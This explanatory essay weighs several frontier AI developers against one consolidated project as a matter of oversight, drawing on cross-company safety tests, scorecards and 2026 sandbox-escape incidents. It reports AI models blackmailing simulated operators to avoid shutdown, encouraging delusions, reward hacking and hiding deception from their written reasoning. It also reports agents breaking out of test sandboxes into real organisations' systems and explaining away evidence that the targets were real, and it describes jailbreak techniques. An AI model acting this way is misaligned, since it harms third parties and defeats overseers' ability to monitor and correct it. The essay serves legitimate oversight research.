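# Several frontier AI developers or one: what each arrangement does for oversight

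## The question and the arrangements being compared

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them, because training such a model takes a very large stock of specialised chips and a great deal of money. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could concentrate on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. At the end of 2026 the leading developers are three competing American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers have asked whether a single project, under one government or several, should replace them.

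Under plurality, the present arrangement, several frontier developers have separate owners and managers, and none answers to another. Consolidation would bring frontier development into one project through merger, law, state ownership or treaty. The choice between them matters a good deal to overseers, meaning anyone outside a developer who has to judge or restrain it, whether a regulator, a legislature, a court, an auditor or the public.

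A frontier AI developer knows far more about its models than its overseers do. Belfield wrote in 2024 that, until recently, governments had learned of a new frontier model only when the company announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. Much of that gap remains. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* In November 2026, OpenAI published an internal measure of how well its models predict text, on which a lower figure is better. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated from the company's chart that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, scored about 0.76 and that a model the public cannot use scored about 0.73. Outsiders had no way to calculate the second figure. A regulator also cannot compare it directly with a figure from Anthropic,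 because each company computes the measure on its own data.

Outside testing narrows the gap somewhat. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, both examined Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such testers depend on the access the developer grants. An embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to its unreleased models and records) would see more.

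### What an overseer may gain from several developers

A regulator that oversees only one company has little evidence against which to check that company's claims about what is possible. If there are several companies, one firm's practice is evidence of what another could do. For example, two companies restrict access to models with strong hacking skills. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its verification programmes and to enterprise customers of its security product, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Cyber for approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If a third company sold an equally capable model to anyone and claimed that vetting customers was unworkable, the regulator could cite both firms as counterexamples. But comparison reveals only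 the best practice in use, which may still be poor, and companies choose how they compare themselves with others. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a claim that it had beaten Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), because the leaderboard had left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

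Overseers also learn from a developer's staff. An employee who objects to what she has seen may risk her career by speaking up if the whole field has one employer. If there are several, she can resign, speak up and find work elsewhere. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned in public about the risks of more powerful systems. The freedom to leave doesn't determine what people will say when they do, and Coxon argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first.

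Competing developers may also catch errors in each other's models. Few people outside the frontier developers have the skill to find a subtle fault in a frontier model. A rival's engineers do, and their employer may gain when a competitor's product looks unsafe. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists this scrutiny among the good effects of competition. But a rival may keep a finding to itself or miss the fault. Reviewers or developers may also have a shared blind spot, a flaw they all miss for a common reason, such as similar training data or faith in the same test. Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, could add to the problem because the newer model may pick up the older one's faults along with its skills. Two models related in this way provide a less independent check on each other than their separate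 ownership suggests.

### What plurality may cost, and what consolidation may cost

Race pressure is the incentive to cut precautions because a rival may launch first. A company considering two more months of tests has to ask who will launch in the meantime, and leads at the frontier are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead since then lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation that maintains the index. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between 7 October and 18 November 2026, by the count in Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). That pace shows how closely the companies compete, though it doesn't prove that any of them skipped a test. Competition can also encourage precautions. In a race to the top, developers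 try to look or be safer than their rivals, which rewards real safety only if customers or regulators can tell the difference. A single project would not end all racing, since its own teams might compete and foreign developers would remain.

A second disadvantage of having several developers is that there are more places where something can go wrong. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. Each additional developer adds staff, buildings and computer systems that a thief could target, and managers who might release a model rashly. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Some developers deliberately release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and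 they cannot recall the copies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that one such model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had shipped them to users. A single project would have fewer places to guard, but it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough it might employ as many people who could leak or steal as the separate firms had.

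Several developers may also find it hard to agree to slow down. Each has to believe that the others will slow down too and needs some way to check, and one refusal may be enough to bring the rest back into the race. In August 2026 the leading companies seemed to be holding back, but no formal agreement bound them (Siegler, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). By October Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown, but neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing (El Financiero, *La IA china acorta distancias*, 2026). The head of a single project could stop work without anyone else's consent, but could also refuse to stop, with no other developer whose restraint might shame or reassure the project into changing course.

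The main drawback of consolidation is concentrated power. A sole developer would hold the most capable systems, with no close domestic competitor and no commercial need to sell the best of them. If it belonged to the government, or worked closely with it, many of its overseers would answer to the same people as its managers. A law could require audits, open access and limits on what the project may do. But Forethought points out that these safeguards would depend on policy, which is easier to reverse than the need to survive against competitors. The possibility of a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in a model to serve a particular person or group, adds to the worry, because a single project would leave fewer independent people able to look for one.

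### From separate firms to one project

The arrangements under debate form a rough scale.

| Arrangement | Usual owner | Frontier teams | The state's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms | Private shareholders | Several | General law only |
| Separate firms under common rules | Private shareholders | Several | The same tests or duties for every firm |
| Soft nationalization | Private shareholders, perhaps with a state minority stake | Usually several | Control through contracts, orders and reviews |
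| Single national project | The state, or a company that it directs | One or more, inside one project | Direction of all frontier work in the country |
| Single international project | Several states, perhaps with companies | One or more, inside one project | Joint direction by the member states |

Common rules can be light or strict. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models across the industry. Under Belfield's stricter version, companies would notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computation, then meet security standards, and might eventually need permission to train or release a model. The companies would remain separate and keep competing.

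Soft nationalization is state control over private developers through contracts, orders, reviews or minority stakes, without full ownership. The boundary between it and common rules is blurred. A review that applies one published test to every developer belongs with the rules, while an official's discretion to hold back a particular company's model is closer to state control. A single national project is a state-directed effort that does all frontier development in a country. Other countries can still run their own.

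A single international project is one frontier effort under several governments, with rival frontier training forbidden or absent. Proposals differ over who would lead it. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, which would start with a pilot and absorb the remaining projects later. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out one researcher's preferred design for a joint effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Belfield also proposes two forms of international control that could work with many developers in place: an international agency to monitor national rules, and an agreement to keep advanced chips from countries whose rules the agency has not certified.

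The scale combines ownership, the number of teams and the degree of state control, which can vary independently. Google owned two leading AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in 2023. The American government owns two nuclear weapons laboratories with separate design teams. A government that can forbid a company's releases has control over it without owning shares, and a government can also own shares without giving orders. A single national project could therefore have two teams check each other's models. This would keep some of the error-catching that rivals provide, as long as the teams' common superior could not suppress their findings. Ten private firms would be less independent than their number suggests if they all needed the same official's consent.

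### The frontier developers at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026: Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Fable 5.2 and Astra tie at about 174 on Epoch's index, according to Parekh, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) confirms that they top it. Fable 5.2 ranks first on a second index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. But that score comes from its most expensive setting, and one step down the leaders tie at 62, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

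Meta is further back, though ahead of every Chinese developer on the Artificial Analysis index. Elon Musk's xAI also competes, and some users have trial access to its Grok 4.8, according to HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*. Amazon and Microsoft now build models of their own. Counting brand names would overstate the number of separate developers, since Apple bases its models on Google's Gemini (Shivam, 2026, *AI in 2026*).

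China has more contenders, but none leads. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. These include large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, the maker of GLM. Most publish the weights of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, although Alibaba withheld those of Qwen4-Max, its November release.

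How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the measure. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For open-weight models from any country, it gives an average lag since January 2026 of four months, or eight points on the index. Those two figures don't match closely, because Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. In hacking skills, the open-weight lag is six to seven months. All these figures date models by their public release. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the American lead over China to account for models that American companies keep in-house.

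The gap between Chinese and American developers may be growing. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the price, according to El Financiero. By late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index with 47 points, 18 behind Fable 5.2, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the possible gap at up to nine months. The fall is partly due to a change in Artificial Analysis's method, which slightly lowered Chinese scores. The shortage of chips is a more lasting handicap for Chinese companies, as the top American ones have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. Whether a developer seven months behind counts as "near" the frontier is a matter of judgement. An overseer worried about a dangerous skill may have roughly seven months before it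 spreads from a few American companies to a Chinese developer that publishes its weights.

Researchers who leave the large firms keep founding new laboratories. Singh, citing The Economist, counts 29 in two years, which have raised $23 billion in total. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and has reportedly raised $8 billion for it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion and released a lower-cost model in November 2026. Fewer than 35 per cent of the 29 had a commercial product on sale, so for now they add more to the number of employers than to the number of frontier developers. A new laboratory can become a frontier developer, as Anthropic did after former OpenAI staff founded it, but this is expensive. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing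 power as MiniMax and Zhipu together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

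## Rival developers testing each other's models

### The exercise of summer 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. The tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, especially when someone tempts or pressures it to do otherwise. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests. OpenAI (2025), in a parallel report, called the exercise the first of its kind.

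Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. All six models were already available to the public, and each company used the other's through the public API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the test prompts.

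For Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude Opus 4 that was willing to help with anything played the user, working from 250 starting prompts. A Claude model then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, such as making bombs or planning attacks, when the instructions at the start of the conversation encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, though o3 also refused harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

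Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, a model urged a user with apparent delusions to seek help, then began encouraging the delusions a few turns later. This was most common in Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In separate staged scenarios, every model at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. The rate was 9% for o3 and 1% for o4-mini, but Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for those two models, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the others'.

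OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Instruction hierarchy** is the rule that a developer's instructions outrank a user's. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores in a test of keeping a password secret.
- **Jailbreaks** are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations each. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions in the past tense, which made a harmful request look like a question about history. o3 resisted those better but sometimes failed on encoded text.
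- **Hallucinations** are invented facts. With web browsing turned off, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made more errors.
- **Scheming** covers lying, deliberate underperformance and similar deception. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

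It is unclear how much of this was new to the company whose models were tested. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched weaknesses it was already working on, and it had already published evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak. Anthropic added most in areas that OpenAI had given less priority. For example, Anthropic had previously reported that its own models sometimes contacted outsiders about apparent wrongdoing without being told to, and the exercise found the same behaviour in all four OpenAI models. OpenAI found that turning reasoning on sometimes made Claude less safe. It also noticed that o3's plans to lie usually appeared openly in its written reasoning, while Opus 4's reasoning often avoided the language of deception even when the model was deceiving, so an overseer relying on that reasoning could miss the deception.

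There is little evidence that the exercise changed any product. Anthropic found that its next model, Opus 4.1, had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy, and OpenAI reported similar gains for GPT-5. Both companies were already working on these problems, so the improvements might have come anyway.

Both reports warned against exact comparisons. OpenAI had developed many of its prompts and scenarios by attacking its own models, and Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, so each test was likely to miss faults specific to the other company's models. The testers also knew their own models better. Anthropic's software made OpenAI's models call tools (such as a file search) in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-calling errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic could not test o3-pro because its software did not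 support the model. When OpenAI's staff checked the jailbreak scores by hand, they found the automatic grader had marked many acceptable answers as failures, most often answers from Claude. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

Timing is a more serious limit for an overseer. The exercise covered models that customers were already using, not those that companies keep in-house for months. It also depended on both companies' consent.

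### The attempt to repeat it in 2026

Both companies planned to widen the tests and hoped that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta would take similar approaches, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But relations between the two were already strained. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in August 2025, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while they built new GPT models.

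OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on a second round of testing in 2026, The Information reported on 21 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, according to a Chinese summary of that reporting, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data and would have had API access to the other's commercial models but, as in the first exercise, not to unreleased ones.

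Accounts differ on whether the negotiations continued. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described them as still under way. But Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, citing a podcast's summary of the coverage, said the companies had abandoned the deal at the contract stage for unknown reasons. The Information's own headline fits Ehsan's account better, and no signed agreement seems to have followed by late November.

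In September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). That work did not necessarily include testing one another's models. In November OpenAI gave deep access to four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). None of them is a rival developer, and at least one, Apollo, will see some models before their release.

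Ehsan, writing for investors, suggests several reasons why a company's lawyers might resist cross-testing. A rival learns where the model is weak, and could use its answers for distillation. The promise not to keep data would have dealt with part of that problem. Also, if a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company releases the model anyway, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who has suggested a similar idea, said the liability in such a case would be enormous. A company that stays out avoids this risk, so a voluntary scheme discourages any firm from joining first. A law that bound every developer would remove that disadvantage, but it would not stop two dominant firms from approving each other's models too easily, a danger Ehsan also raises.

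A single project would avoid most of these legal obstacles, since its teams would have no trade secrets to protect from each other. It would also have no domestic competitor with a commercial reason to find fault with its models.

### Scorecards published by outsiders

Outsiders can compare developers without the developers' agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of far more capable systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The graders relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

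Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company did better than a D on existential safety. Because the graders mostly see what companies disclose, a developer that is careful but secretive may score worse than one that documents mediocre precautions well.

Several grades had risen since the July 2025 edition, in which OpenAI had a C, Google DeepMind a C- and both DeepSeek and Zhipu an F. This is weak evidence that the index changed how companies behave, because the institute had revised its indicators between the two editions, and new rules in California and the European Union gave companies other reasons to publish safety policies. A bad grade also does a company little harm unless customers, investors or regulators act on it.

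Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, runs a newer scorecard that grades the models themselves, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes its 17 indicators. One is reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. Over 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's larger models did very well on another indicator, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads. These attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against an Nvidia model.

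Comparison with rivals also helps a regulator judge whether a developer could reduce reward hacking further. Astra's lower rate suggests that a small, fast model could do better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which a regulator might not realize from Flash's rate alone. However, Astra is a flagship model, and 25 scenarios make a small sample. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions, but it also developed 12 safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

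### How much four reviewers add

The value of extra reviewers depends on whether they miss the same flaws. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and each of four reviewers finds 30 of them. Each reviewer then has a 0.7 probability of missing a given flaw. If their misses are independent, the probability that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, so together they find about 76 flaws.

Now suppose instead that the same half of the flaws is invisible to every reviewer. Each reviewer catches 60% of the other 50, so each still finds 30. The probability that all four miss a visible flaw is 0.4⁴, or about 0.03. Together they find only about 49 flaws, and adding more reviewers of the same kind can never raise the total above 50.

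| Reviewers | Flaws found if misses are independent | Flaws found if half are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 51 | 42 |
| 4 | 76 | 49 |
| 8 | 94 | 50 |

An overseer can't easily tell which column applies, because each reviewer finds 30 flaws in both. Comparing two reviewers' lists may mislead her. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. If the reviewers were independent, their lists would have about nine flaws in common, and this method would give the correct total of 100 (30 × 30 ÷ 9). With the shared blind spot, the lists would have 18 in common, and the method would give 50. She would conclude that four reviewers had found nearly all the flaws, when they had missed half.

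By the same arithmetic, a fifth reviewer of the same kind as the first four would find less than one more flaw on average, while a reviewer whose methods caught 30% of the flaws invisible to the others would find 15. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what share of a frontier model's flaws all developers would miss.

### Evidence that errors coincide

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program, on the theory that the teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers then ran each program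 on a million random inputs.

Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs two or more programs failed, roughly ten times as many as independence would predict, and on two inputs eight programs failed. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. The programmers were students and the problem was narrow, so the ratio may not apply to AI. Still, writing the programs separately, at different universities, did not make their errors independent.

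*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among three wrong options would produce 33%. Models with the same developer or a similar design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors when they came from different developers. This matters most for frontier developers, whose models are the largest and most accurate.

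In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, the overlap grew as models became more capable. They also found that a model used as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

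That second finding matters for the 2025 exercise because Anthropic used Claude to score both companies' models. Anthropic hid the models' names from the judge in almost all cases, but the judge could still have preferred answers like its own. Any such bias was too weak to put Claude first, since o3 did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on most of the tests.

Both studies mostly measured wrong answers to exam-style questions rather than missed safety flaws, which limits how far their results apply here. Two models that give the same wrong answer in chemistry might still differ in how well they can spot deception in a third.

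Evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tested models from several developers in June 2025, systems from OpenAI, Google and others often resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios, at rates of up to 96%. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic also went beyond their set limits in very similar ways during outside tests in 2026. But reviewers may still catch a flaw that many models share, as when a single developer's test exposed the blackmail problem across the industry.

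Other results show large differences between models. Researchers working with Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did some models from the same company. Gray Swan's reward-hacking rates also vary too widely for the developers to have the same weaknesses in every area. Rivals probably add more than the shared-blind-spot case allows but less than the number of companies suggests, which puts their contribution between the two columns of the table.

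### Organisations may differ more than their models

A defender of plurality can reply that the studies by Kim and Goel compared models, but an overseer relies on organisations. Each company's reviewers have their own tools, habits and motives, and a rival's reviewers have reason to look where the developer would prefer not to. The 2025 reports partly support this. Anthropic concentrated on long conversations in invented settings, while OpenAI spent much of its effort on conflicting instructions and factual errors. Bowman and colleagues argued that no single team could explore all the useful ways to test a model.

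The companies' models also had some different weaknesses. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to act as a mathematics tutor and not reveal the answer. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a student's urgent exam deadline, that sometimes persuaded o3. But Sonnet 4 was more likely to accept claims that the rules had just changed, which o3 resisted. Engineers at either company could have learned from the other's success.

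This variety may not last. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all do much of their safety testing in-house, and that OpenAI and Google combine automated tests with human attempts to break the model. Developers also draw on some of the same outside help. OpenAI designed its scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, whose head, Marius Hobbhahn, helped to arrange the exercise between the two companies. Above all, developers are giving more of the testing to AI. In Anthropic's largest test, Claude wrote the prompts, played the users and scored the answers. As models do more of the reviewing, the results will depend more on how similar the models are and less on how the companies' staff differ.

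Specialist evaluators can use methods that no developer uses. They can find new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), and some have expert knowledge of a particular danger. But they may share a more basic limitation with the developers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings of the test. If every reviewer relies on artificial scenarios, they may all miss a flaw that appears only in real use.

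A single project could still preserve some differences between reviewers. It could have two teams review each other's work, as the two American weapons laboratories do, and give them separate managers, tools and training data. It could also let the reviewers see unreleased models, which the 2025 exercise and the 2026 draft did not. But the teams' common superior would decide how different they could be.

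## The break-ins of 2026 and how they came to light

In 2026, AI agents from four American developers broke into outside organisations' computer systems. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, running programs and using online services. Most of the known break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, for which developers switch off some of a model's safeguards. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. If having several developers helps to expose faults, it should have helped here, and the companies' own accounts can be used to check whether it did.

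### Who found each break-in

The best-documented case involves Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents got into its production systems, partly with login credentials left exposed online. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not yet know whose model the system used.

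According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this exchange as how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

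OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem. In May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another in a shared software store and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were doing the same, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, showed that agents had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, closed the gaps it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. In its first public statement, OpenAI credited its own security team with discovering the activity and did not mention these alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the full account of the missed warnings, which came five weeks later.

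Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three break-ins, the earliest from April. In each, the company had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. Claude gained access to real organisations' systems while trying to complete a fictional exercise. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth break-in, from January.

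Journalists broke the news about Meta. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported from unnamed sources that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered a company's systems and made changes there. Meta then confirmed the incident, according to Fortune (2026). Accounts differ on whether this was on 5 or 6 August. In September, also after a press report, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May (Willison, 2026). The Australian government learned on 10 September of a June incident involving OpenAI's agents and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

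In the table, the delay runs from the event to the day the public learned which developer was responsible, except in the Medicare case.

| Case | When it happened | Who first noticed | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 8 days |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June | Unclear | By 10 September | Unclear; the Australian government knew on 10 September | About 3 months, to the government |
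| Anthropic, first three | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old records | 24 July | 30 July | Over 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth | January | Anthropic, in a later review | August or early September | September | About 8 months |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | By 5 or 6 August | 5 or 6 August, through the press | Unclear |
| Google | May | Unclear | By September | September, through the press | About 4 months |

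In these accounts, no rival developer found a break-in. Hugging Face, a victim, found the first one to become public. Anthropic found its own, and reporters exposed Meta's and Google's. Rivals had little opportunity to find them, since companies keep their test records private and the cross-testing of 2025 covered only models already on sale.

The British AI Security Institute, a government tester with access to more than one company's models, did catch similar behaviour. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The most serious involved fake identities and attempts to influence the people who maintain a piece of open-source software. The institute had deliberately given those agents internet access, so they had not escaped,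 and it found no resulting real-world harm.

### One disclosure leading to another

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its own incident, and wrote that it did so "in response to this incident". That same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, published its account on 30 July and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

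The episode's best evidence for having several developers is that another company's public embarrassment gave Anthropic a reason to look for break-ins and an idea of what to look for. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by then had noticed nothing. The oldest of the three cases had gone unnoticed for about three months, and there is no sign that anyone was about to find it.

The evidence for Meta and Google is weaker. In a statement carried by The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta compared its incident to those at other companies but did not say that their disclosures had led it to search. Meta may have heard the news from Irregular, the outside company that had run the tests for both Meta and Anthropic. After Anthropic alerted it on 27 July, Irregular investigated and found that the same scenario had affected several of its customers. Google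 confirmed its incident about two months after Anthropic called for reviews, and only once reporters had the story.

Competition also influenced how Anthropic described its own failures. In July the company listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's and called its own closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew much of that in a later alignment assessment. Claude had often written that it believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic had largely accepted this. Closer analysis showed that the models tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. When researchers replayed parts of one run with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

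Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. While gathering transcripts for METR to examine, the company found a set it had overlooked, which included the January break-in. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Preparing for an outside investigation therefore improved the company's own search before METR had reported anything.

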